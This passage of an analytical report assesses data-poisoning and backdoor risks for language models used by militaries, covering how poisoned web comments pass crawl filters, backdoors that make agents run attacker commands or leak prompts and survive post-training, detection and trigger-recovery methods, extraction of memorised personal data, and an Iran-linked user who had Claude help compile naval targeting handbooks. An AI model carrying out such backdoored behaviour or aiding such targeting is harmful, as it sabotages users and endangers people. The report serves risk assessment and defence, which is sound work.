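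Anthropic, whose staff worked on the study, calls the behaviours low-stakes in its summary. The company says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful backdoors, and notes that backdoors that corrupt code or bypass safety restrictions proved harder to plant in earlier work.

A newer result supports this caution. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model run an attacker's program on the user's computer. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a model with 4 billion parameters did so on just 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 tries at each. The documents were shorter than those in the gibberish study, so the total amount of poisoned text was similar, at about 500,000 tokens, but the effect was far weaker. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Hu and colleagues tested their model after post-training and had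 only a single run at this dose. Larger doses also worked much better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that 250 documents would be enough for any backdoor an enemy might want.

### Getting past the filters

In both studies the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, which a real attacker can't do. Anthropic argues that getting documents into the training data was always the attacker's main problem, and that someone who could guarantee that one poisoned page was included could make that page longer.

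Graf and colleagues tried to measure how likely poisoned text is to enter training data when it is posted as comments under other people's articles. An attacker needs no website to do this, and the comments appear on pages that a developer has no reason to distrust. The researchers took 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers of their own. They then ran the copies through the software that turned web pages into training text for Dolma 3.

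After the software extracted the main text from each page, 71.9% of the planted comments remained. The filters for spam, language and quality then passed only 5.5% of the affected pages. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen web page would end up in the training data. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the data would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider attempts on that scale feasible with automated commenting.

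The same pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, hardly more often than the poisoned versions, so most of the losses had nothing to do with the poison. Advertisements failed completely as a route for poison because Common Crawl saves a page before they load.

The estimate of 190,000 pages could be too high or too low. It counts every page without a comment section as a failed attempt, but an attacker would skip those pages. Counting only pages with comment sections lowers the estimate to about 6,300. On the other hand, nobody posted anything on a live website, where some comment sections are closed to strangers, and moderators and spam filters would remove some of the material before a crawler arrived. The large AI companies also run their own crawlers and filters, which may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

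A more serious problem is that the comments were much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used in their successful attack. Those 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, mostly gibberish, while the comments averaged 37.5 words. At that length, 250 comments would contain fewer than 10,000 words, and no experiment has shown that so little text can plant a backdoor. Gibberish is also a poor choice for an attack, because some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

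In their own training experiments, the researchers planted comments that had no trigger and favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, then checked which company the finished model preferred. At the lowest dose, 0.001% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters chose the favoured company 63.7% of the time, up from 52.5% without poison. Later fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the shift. That dose is about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments in the final corpus at roughly 50 tokens each. To get that many in at the measured odds, an attacker would have to try about 8 million pages. A determined state might manage this, but it is much more work than the headline number implies.

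### Bad data that has already got in

Some activists who object to AI companies copying their work have built tools that feed crawlers rubbish, which is close to a live test of whether poisoned data can enter training. Poison Fountain generates plausible text and computer code with deliberate mistakes, and Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-made pages. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the output of such tools in public training data.

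Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three such websites in Common Crawl's releases for the first half of 2026. They also found one older Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset that developers can download and use as it is. They had searched the parts of FineWeb that came from two crawls, which had captured 36 pages of the maze. That pass rate of about 3% matches what they had predicted by running the maze's pages through FineWeb's filters.

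Some poisoned material gets through filters far more often. Zhang and colleagues had three people check a sample of Poison Fountain's code, and 66.5% of the pieces contained a real defect. Even so, 93.6% of the tool's code passed the filters behind StarCoder2, an open model for programming, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the tool's prose passed, depending on the filters. Most of the rejections came from a rule about text formatting, which rejected genuine technical manuals even more often.

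The researchers also ran the documents from three published poisoning attacks through the same filters. The poisoned versions passed at nearly the same rate as the clean originals, with a difference of at most 6.4 percentage points. The filters check whether a page looks like good writing or working code, so a false statement in good prose can pass.

None of this shows that a commercial model has a backdoor. The activists' pages contain errors but no triggers, and Zhang and colleagues trained no models on them. The developers of the tools ran all three websites themselves, and the result for code assumes that somebody uploads the code to a public repository. But the study does show that people with no special access have put deliberately bad text into a dataset that developers train on, and that public filters can't be relied on to stop more of it. Khlaaf and colleagues are right about that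 part. Outsiders can't determine whether a few hundred coordinated documents with a trigger have entered the corpus of any particular commercial model.

### Hired annotators

A contractor who writes or rates post-training examples has a big advantage over somebody who posts comments. The contractor's work goes into the training data unless a reviewer rejects it, and it is mixed with much less other data.

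Souly and colleagues also tested poisoned examples in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and repeated some of the work on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. As in pretraining, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely affected it. The models behaved normally on other prompts and did about as well on standard tests as models without the backdoor.

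They also cite an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Another cited work, by Rando and Tramèr, covers poisoning the ratings that teach a model which answers people prefer. There is therefore decent evidence that this route is technically feasible.

There is very little evidence on how practical this would be. Souly and colleagues say adversaries could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply such data, but add that the feasibility of this is "less well studied". No estimate comparable to Graf and colleagues' 0.13% exists for annotators. Such an estimate would depend on how many examples one worker contributes, how often a second person checks them, and whether anybody compares different workers' output, and companies rarely publish any of this. State intelligence services have plenty of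 experience in getting people hired under false pretences, but they would have to risk an agent who could be traced through a contract and a bank account, whereas a comment on a website can be anonymous.

### What governments have done

The best-known government effort is Russian. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the making of a multilingual model, the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites in February 2024 that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages. Later investigators, among them the American Sunlight Project, reported that this network, known as Pravda, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. They concluded from the network's behavior that its apparent aim was to flood the training data of language models rather than to reach human readers, a tactic now called "LLM grooming". TildeOpen's developers took the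 threat seriously enough to filter the network's websites out of their training data.

Governments also influence models without necessarily trying to. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models answered the same questions about China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. They attribute this to the training data, because in countries with less press freedom, more of the available material in the local language follows the government's line. Their comparison across countries found a matching pattern, although they acknowledge that this part is only a correlation. They suspect that states will now have more reason to control the media, because doing so also shapes what models tell people.

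The effect is probably strongest where there is little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles and reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. An analyst who asks a model to summarise Uyghur news may be relying on one that learned much of its Uyghur from the Chinese government.

Slant in a model's answers is a problem for intelligence work, but it is easier to detect than a backdoor. A buyer can look for slant by asking the same question in two languages, as Waight and colleagues did. That test would miss a backdoor unless the tester guessed the trigger. Slant also tends to require many documents, because the state's version has to compete with everyone else's. A trigger, however, can be a phrase that appears nowhere else in the corpus, in which case the model learns about it only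 from the attacker's documents.

The Pravda network is therefore evidence of motive and capacity. If one in a hundred of its articles from 2024 reached a corpus, that would be 36,000 documents, more than twice the 14,000 in the more cautious estimate for a gibberish backdoor. The articles described in *TildeOpen LLM* are propaganda, though, and come from websites investigators have already identified. A government that wanted to plant a backdoor would have little reason to use such conspicuous sites, and blocking the Pravda network would not keep out a few thousand documents spread across sites that nobody suspects.

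## Judging whether a backdoor would survive and be found

A backdoor planted through poisoned training text may never cause harm, because post-training or a military customer's own fine-tuning could remove it. If neither does, the buyer has to find the backdoor without knowing its trigger.

### What survives post-training

Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors trained into a model after pretraining could survive later safety training. It remained unclear whether backdoors from poisoned web text in the pretraining data would survive too. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested this on models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. (This Zhang is not the one who searched Common Crawl for activists' pages.) They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then gave it clean post-training on example answers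 and on people's preferences between answers.

Three of the four attacks lasted. Models poisoned to write gibberish after a trigger did so for up to 100% of prompts, and without the trigger their answers were indistinguishable from a clean model's. Another trigger made models repeat whatever was in their prompt, which could expose secret reports pasted in by an intelligence unit if the enemy could also see the answers. Models also remained biased towards planted products and false facts, with no trigger needed.

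The attack that failed was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests when it saw the trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour, so the failure is only mildly reassuring about larger ones. They also tried the gibberish attack with less poisoned data, and it still lasted when the poison made up 0.001% of the training data, or about a million tokens.

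Hu and colleagues tested agents, which are models whose written commands a computer carries out. Their smallest dose of poisoned data rarely made a model run an attacker's program, but a dose of 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus worked much more often, at least with one kind of trigger. They compared two kinds, a rare string that doesn't occur in ordinary text and file paths that contained an AI company's name. The table gives the success rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

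| Model size | Company name: at least 1 success in 32 tries | Company name: single try | Rare string: at least 1 success in 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The company-name trigger also worked on file paths that were not in the poisoned data, so the models had learned a general pattern. This is the more worrying result for an armed force because an analyst could include the name of a weapon or a town in an ordinary request, whereas an attacker has to insert a rare string into the model's input.

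Clean post-training barely weakened this backdoor. The largest model's score was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Its average score straight after pretraining was only 30%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the model not yet having learned the format in which it would later receive requests. A buyer should therefore test the finished product, since a backdoor can be nearly dormant in the pretrained model and work well after post-training.

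The three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24% to 84%, so luck plays a large part. A dose of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. To get that many in through web comments, at the success rate Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would have to try close to 400 million pages. Hu and colleagues tested smaller doses only with the rare string, so nobody knows how few documents the more dangerous trigger needs. The harmful action was one fixed command, and they did not show that a model could learn sabotage that adapts to the situation, such as leaving the tanks out of whatever report it is summarising.

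None of these experiments included fine-tuning on military data, so its effect on a backdoor can only be inferred. The backdoor survived the first stage of Hu and colleagues' post-training, which used more than 140,000 examples, nearly half of them command-line work of the kind the backdoor exploited. A contractor adapting a model to summarise field reports will probably use fewer examples and has no reason to include the trigger, so a simple backdoor would probably survive that fine-tuning too.

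However, further clean training weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, and researchers have also tried to remove backdoors deliberately. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training made removal more effective in the models tested, even though the defenders didn't know the trigger. A buyer could reasonably ask for this treatment, but it would be hard to confirm that it had worked on a backdoor nobody had found.

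### Screening the training data

Unlike most buyers, a developer can look for poisoned text before training starts. General quality filters let it through if it is well written. A more targeted search might look for an odd phrase that keeps appearing beside the same odd behaviour, though this only works if the phrase is in the data.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to give secret responses to secret prompts, neither of which appeared in the training text. They used poisoned passages that pushed a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would have. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data, but they acknowledge that the method could also plant harmful behaviour.

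The poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and scores on standard tests hardly changed. The largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, matched the secret responses so closely that an unpoisoned model would have had less than a 1 in 10⁵⁵ chance of doing the same. The researchers counted a secret token as learned if it was among the model's most likely next tokens, which is a weaker test than requiring the model to produce it in an answer. They also did not test whether the secrets survived post-training.

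Searching this corpus for the trigger would have found nothing. However, the poisoned passages read like gibberish, which leaves the attack very exposed to quality screening. When Bouaziz and colleagues ran a publicly available quality classifier over the passages, it marked every one as low quality. An attacker would also have to know how the target model splits text into tokens.

Hu and colleagues' poison has the opposite strengths. It reads like ordinary technical writing, so a quality filter is unlikely to remove it, but the trigger and the harmful command are visible in the text. A developer who counted repeated commands would have a fair chance of noticing one that appeared in half a million documents, but a much smaller chance if it appeared in only the few hundred that sufficed for a gibberish backdoor. Poison written in natural prose that never mentioned the trigger would be very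 hard to screen out, but neither study produced any.

### Inspecting weights and activations

Someone with access to a model's weights can look for a backdoor without guessing its trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that measures how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and compares the changes with those in clean models. It detected every backdoored model among 50 suspect models. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because they had been trained with smaller adjustments at each step than the models used to set the alarm threshold. After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six.

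This is about as good as published detection results get, but six clean models is a very small sample. A method that wrongly flagged two in five clean models would make no errors on six of them about 5% of the time. A harmless change in the training recipe was enough to cause the early false alarms, which is also a reason to be cautious about detection rates in general.

The method suits a buyer who has the original model and wants to check what a contractor did to it. It is less likely to help with web poisoning, because a backdoor from pretraining would already be in the original model, and fine-tuning might not change it much.

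Other methods monitor the model while it runs. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment on models with planted backdoors in which probes detected, with an AUROC above 99%, that the model was about to misbehave. This means that a probe scored a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes were trained on general examples that did not contain the trigger. The result doesn't directly give a false-alarm rate, which depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

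*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a backdoor alarm that uses a time-saving setup many AI services already have, in which a small "draft" model predicts the next words and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor activates, the large model's output differs from what the draft model predicted, so it rejects more of the predictions. In the main experiments, the alarm missed only 0.0% to 0.3% of triggered queries, and most false alarms came from short answers to innocent questions.

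This alarm may stay off if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, because the two models would then agree. A company that can't trace its training data could cause this unknowingly by training both models on the same crawl. Buying the draft model from a different company would help only if that company's crawler hadn't picked up the same pages.

A customer may not have access to the activations needed for a probe or the weights needed for a weight comparison. A customer who can only send prompts and read answers would have to ask the developer or a trusted laboratory to run these checks.

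### Working backwards to the trigger

Testers use trigger reconstruction to try to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model. This is harder for language models than for image classifiers because words can't be adjusted in tiny steps the way pixels can, and because testers usually don't know what the backdoor makes the model do.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes how an earlier scanner, BAIT, avoided the second problem by searching for the planted response. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the model continues with the same text regardless of the question. The method misses backdoors and raises false alarms on models that write code, because code is highly structured even when nothing has been planted.

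A Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack relies on models memorising the examples that poisoned them. It samples text from the model, collects strings that keep recurring and ranks them as possible triggers. For backdoors with a fixed output, it found 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. It was less consistent when the backdoor made models write insecure code, where the output varied. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

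A clean scan is useful evidence at these rates. Suppose a buyer initially puts the chance that a model has a backdoor of the kind the scanner can handle at 5%. If the scanner misses 12% of such backdoors, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6%. The buyer still learns almost nothing about other kinds of backdoor. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that sample is also small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time.

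The idea behind the scanner doesn't always hold. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 sampled texts had anything to do with the backdoor. This suggests that a trigger made of style or meaning is much harder to extract than a fixed phrase. The experiment covered one backdoor and only the sampling step, so it doesn't give a miss rate for the complete scanner.

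The same paper examined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from China, with a different method that scores existing text. Politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out more than any other group, which the researchers took as a sign of deliberate censorship in post-training. This is a rare case of such a tool finding hidden behaviour in a released model rather than one the researchers had tampered with themselves.

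*ToxScreen* (2026) provides the largest set of test cases, about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that search for a trigger by gradual optimisation never recovered one and found general jailbreaks instead. Another method, which ranks a list of candidate strings by how often each one causes the bad behaviour, succeeded wherever the backdoor itself worked.

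This is encouraging, but the ranking can only find a trigger that is on the list, and the tester has to know what bad behaviour to count. A military tester could easily fill a list with weapons, units, place names and code words from the intended mission. Scoring the answers is harder. Gibberish is easy to count, but recognising that a summary has left out a tank requires someone who knows what the original report contained.

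*BackFlush* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier detectors, most of which assume an obvious trigger and a narrow response, such as a fixed hateful phrase. These detectors don't work as well on misinformation or on triggers based on meaning, so the published rates are best for crude backdoors.

### What failure-free tests can prove

Most military buyers will start with ordinary testing, in which they give the model typical tasks and count its mistakes. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *n* is roughly 3/*p*. So about 3,000 failure-free trials support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, meaning that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would have at most a 5% chance of passing. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000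 failure-free trials.

The first three columns below give the Safety Integrity Levels from Khlaaf and Myers West's paper, and the last gives the formula's result for the highest failure rate each level allows.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Risk-reduction factor | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 299 |
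| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 29,956 |

A single failure raises the total number of trials needed, from 2,995 to about 4,740 for the limit of 1 in 1,000. Running the model 30,000 times for the top level is easy, but judging the results may be slow. A linguist who spent five minutes checking each translation would need about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

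The larger difficulty is that the result applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible sequences. A laboratory that tested a million every second would need about four years to try them all, and it would have to know that the trigger was three tokens long. If it tested 30,000 sequences chosen at random, the chance of finding the trigger would be about 1 in 4 billion.

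Testing with realistic messages doesn't solve this either. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary message in a million, a test with 30,000 messages has about a 3% chance of including it. A model with a backdoor could therefore meet the numerical requirement for the highest level. Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI red-teaming to stress-testing, in which engineers try extreme or unusual inputs. Trying such inputs is also a poor way to find a trigger, because a trigger can be an ordinary phrase.

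A tester may use an ordinary trigger by accident, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. Hu and colleagues' largest model ran the harmful command on about half of single tries when a file path contained the company name, so a tester who included five such requests would probably have seen this. The rare string worked on only 1.8% of tries, so even a tester who already knew it would need about 165 different prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the harmful command run at least once. Tests should therefore include the real names and phrases of the mission, and the buyer should repeat the tests when those names change.

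Standard benchmarks are much less useful, because a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on common tests, against 58.3% for a clean model. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples. However, *ToxScreen* found that some backdoored models scored oddly on tests of truthfulness or became easier to jailbreak, so an unexplained change is worth investigating.

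### Whether a backdoor can be undetectable

The argument from sabotage would be much stronger if nobody could detect a backdoor even in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves something close to this for some models. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with it can change a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it.

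Goldwasser and colleagues' more general proof covers the case where a bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. The company can add a backdoor to any classifier by building in a check for a digital signature, the mathematics used to verify who sent an electronic document. Without the key, it isn't practical to find even one application that the altered classifier treats differently from the original. They also show that this backdoor can survive further training.

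The other proof shows that no efficient test can tell the altered classifier from a clean one, even if the bank also has the weights and the training data. The proof applies to two fairly simple kinds of classifier and assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems.

These proofs assume that the attacker trains the model, so they support concern about a malicious supplier much more than concern about text planted on sites like Wikipedia. An outsider who posts web pages has far less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues write that data-poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces. The proofs also concern classifiers, and the proof that a backdoor can be hidden from a buyer with full access to the model does not cover language models like ChatGPT.

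Knowing where the training data came from would not rule out a backdoor either. In the case where the bank can see everything, the company trains on exactly the data it is supposed to use and tampers only with the random numbers that start the process, so a perfect record of who wrote every document would not reveal the tampering. The buyer would need evidence about how the training was done, including where the random numbers came from.

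Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if poisoned examples can teach a model the rule that decides what counts as a trigger, a defender can learn that rule too. The defender needs the model's weights and at least as many labelled examples of triggering and harmless inputs as the attacker used. Consistent with the theory, experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted recovery.

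The theorem relies on labelled examples, and a defender who has them already knows some inputs that set off the backdoor. It is therefore more useful after an incident than before a purchase. Kaneko distinguishes recovering the rule from noticing that a backdoor exists, and the proof addresses only recovery. The proof also doesn't cover training text that an attacker has optimised around a secret, and the passages in *Winter Soldier* appear to be text of this kind.

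"Undetectable" is therefore too strong a word for a backdoor planted through web text. Researchers have detected most of the simple ones they looked for, in models of up to 14 billion parameters and in some cases 70 billion. However, none of those results comes from a frontier model, and very few of the tests involved sabotage as subtle as a missing sentence. A more defensible claim is that ordinary acceptance testing would probably miss a backdoor, and that a specialist scan can make one less likely without ruling it out. Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues think it is more realistic to check an agent's commands before they run.

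## Judging what personal data in a model could reveal

Unlike a backdoor, which an enemy has to plant, personal data gets into models through ordinary web crawling. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues audited 0.1% of DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. In that sample they confirmed thousands of identity documents, including passports, driving licences and birth certificates, and more than 800 job applications from real people. CommonPool's makers had used software to blur faces, but the researchers estimate that it missed about 102 million.

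The audit shows what personal data a web crawl picks up, but not whether a model trained on that data would reveal it. Developers mostly use CommonPool to train models that match pictures with captions, and such models can't write out a passport number. Khlaaf and colleagues' argument also requires that adversaries can extract such data, infer it with a model's help, or obtain data that a military adds by fine-tuning. The evidence is much stronger for some of these routes than for others.

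### Extracting what a model has memorised

Memorisation means that a model has retained a training passage closely enough to reproduce it, and training-data extraction means recovering such passages by querying the model. *Retracing the Past* (2025) defines a text as extractably memorised if someone with no access to the training data can write a prompt that makes the model reproduce it exactly, and counts only matches of at least 50 tokens. This threshold suits books and news articles, but a name with a phone number is much shorter, so such a test can miss what an intelligence service would most want.

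The best-known result is now nearly three years old. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages. Almost 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers. However, they confirmed the matches against a large archive of public web text, so any passage they could verify was already on the web. They also couldn't choose whose details came out.

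Later work focuses on personal details and is stricter about excluding false ones. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that gave GPT-J-6B, an older open model, 5,000 nearly empty prompts. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 distinct email addresses that appear in the Enron emails, a collection of a bankrupt energy company's messages included in the model's training data. Checking against the training data matters because a model asked for an address almost always writes something that looks like one, whether or not it exists.

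Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, used the same emails to test newer and much larger models. They asked each model for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees, leaving out any address that followed an obvious pattern, such as the first name, a dot and the surname. They also asked for any Enron addresses the model could produce, without supplying a name. Then they trained each model further, rewarding it for correct answers to 1,052 general factual questions that contained no email addresses or other personal data of the kind they were testing for.

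| Model | Correct addresses for 200 names: before | After | Real addresses listed without a name: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10 | 27 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 | 50 | 83 |

The models never produced any of the 100 invented addresses that the researchers used as a control, so they were recalling addresses rather than guessing. After fine-tuning on harmless material, scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, and refusal rates stayed the same or fell by a few points. A buyer who checked only those two measures would not have noticed that the model now gave out more than twice as many private addresses. The figures somewhat overstate how well the attack works, though, because Zhang and Mireshghallah report each model at the point in training where it recovered the most addresses.

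The Enron emails are also close to a best case for an attacker, because people have copied them around the web for two decades and models are much more likely to memorise repeated text. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks*, found that models generate a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A drone operator's home address probably appears once, if at all, while a general's office address may be on hundreds of pages but is already public. The people most at risk are those whose private details leaked in a data breach and then spread across many sites.

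Extraction is easier when an attacker already has part of a document than when they have only a person's name, as *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) notes from earlier work. An intelligence service with half of a leaked personnel list might therefore recover more from a model than someone without the list could. Larger models also memorise more. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which researchers reconstructed certain books almost completely from open models. Among similar languages, those with less text tend to show more memorisation, so people who write in a small language of interest to a foreign army may be at greater risk.

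None of these experiments tested a current model from OpenAI, Google or xAI, the companies whose models the Pentagon now uses most visibly. Those models have probably memorised some personal data too. But the published yields suggest that extracting data from a model is a poor way to learn about a particular soldier. They mostly show that a determined attacker can collect a random assortment of contact details.

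Khlaaf and colleagues also mention membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that the attacks barely beat random guessing on most of the pretrained models they tested. They attribute this partly to the size of the training sets and the small number of times a model is trained on each text. Even a successful attack would reveal little about web data, since it is no secret that a crawler visited a public page. But if a model were fine-tuned on informant reports, an attack could reveal that a certain person's name was in them, which would be secret. The pretraining result may not apply to such a model, because fine-tuning sets are small and models are often trained on them several times.

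### Inferring facts about people

A model can reveal facts about a person that it never memorised, by inferring them from what the person writes. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the posts of 520 real Reddit users and asked them to infer attributes such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three was right about 95% of the time. In one example, the clue to the writer's location is a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

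The model learned from its training that Melbourne has hook turns, but the fact about the person came from the posts in the prompt. As in Khlaaf and colleagues' face-recognition example, removing personal data from training would make little difference, because the ability comes from ordinary knowledge about cities, jobs and slang.

The 85% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human annotators, who had read the posts and supplied the answers with the help of a search engine. GPT-4's advantage was in cost and speed. Staab and colleagues estimate that it was about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than the human work. That could be a large gain for an intelligence service with millions of posts and a few hundred analysts.

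Newer studies have used AI to identify people, not just infer their attributes. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* cites studies in which AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and re-identified some participants in a set of interviews from which the publishers had removed identifying details. AI companies have begun to test for related skills. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's new evaluations include using fragmentary information to locate people, and that models are making consistent progress on simulated intelligence tasks.

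Mistakes limit what anyone can do with such inferences. Suppose an adversary searches the posts of a million people for 1,000 intelligence officers, using a model that classifies 90% of the officers and 90% of everyone else correctly. It would flag 900 officers and 99,900 other people, so less than 1% of the list would be officers. The list would still be useful for sending fraudulent emails, since the sender loses nothing by emailing the wrong person, but it would be a terrible basis for an airstrike. Just Security also cites a study of five language models that overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%, so the model's own confidence is a poor way to shorten the list.

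### What Iran did with commercial models

The claim that Iran used commercial AI models to locate US bases resembles two documented cases, but it doesn't quite match either of them.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a user linked to Iran who had Claude help build a program that compiled "targeting handbooks" on US naval forces. The material included identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, and a list of public websites that exposed naval movements. It also included a roster of US personnel, which the user had scraped from the captions of public military photographs. The user also had Claude catalogue known weaknesses in ships' communications and control equipment. Anthropic banned the account and gives no indication that anyone used the handbooks in an attack.

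The case involving military bases concerned satellite images. International Business Times UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*, citing ABC News, reports that US Defense Intelligence Agency officials assessed in April 2026 that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using such data to refine plans for missile and drone strikes. Lawfare describes one Chinese company, MizarVision, that combines Western and Chinese data and uses AI to catalogue aircraft, missile defences and activity at US bases in the Middle East. There is no sign that anybody asked a chatbot where the bases were, although these products are commercial and use AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) reports that American officials disagreed about how much of a threat the products posed.

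Iran had other ways to find US forces. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 9, 2026* (2026), US officials said in March that Russia had shared the locations of American ships and aircraft, and in May the United States sanctioned several Chinese entities for giving Iran satellite imagery of US facilities. Iran's best-documented use of American chatbots is hacking. The Financial Times' *How Iran's military harnesses ChatGPT* reports that Iranian hackers use them to develop malware and write convincing messages in Hebrew and Arabic. OpenAI said the hackers used ChatGPT for research, translation, debugging and help with scripts, according to Herald Business.

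In the naval case, the personal data came from the web at the time of use. Claude's training gave it the skill to write the program, but a model trained without personal data could have written the same program and collected the same captions. The Navy could probably do more to prevent such a roster by leaving sailors' names out of its captions than by asking AI companies to clean their training data. Experts quoted in CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) likewise describe AI as speeding up work that Iran already did with public information.

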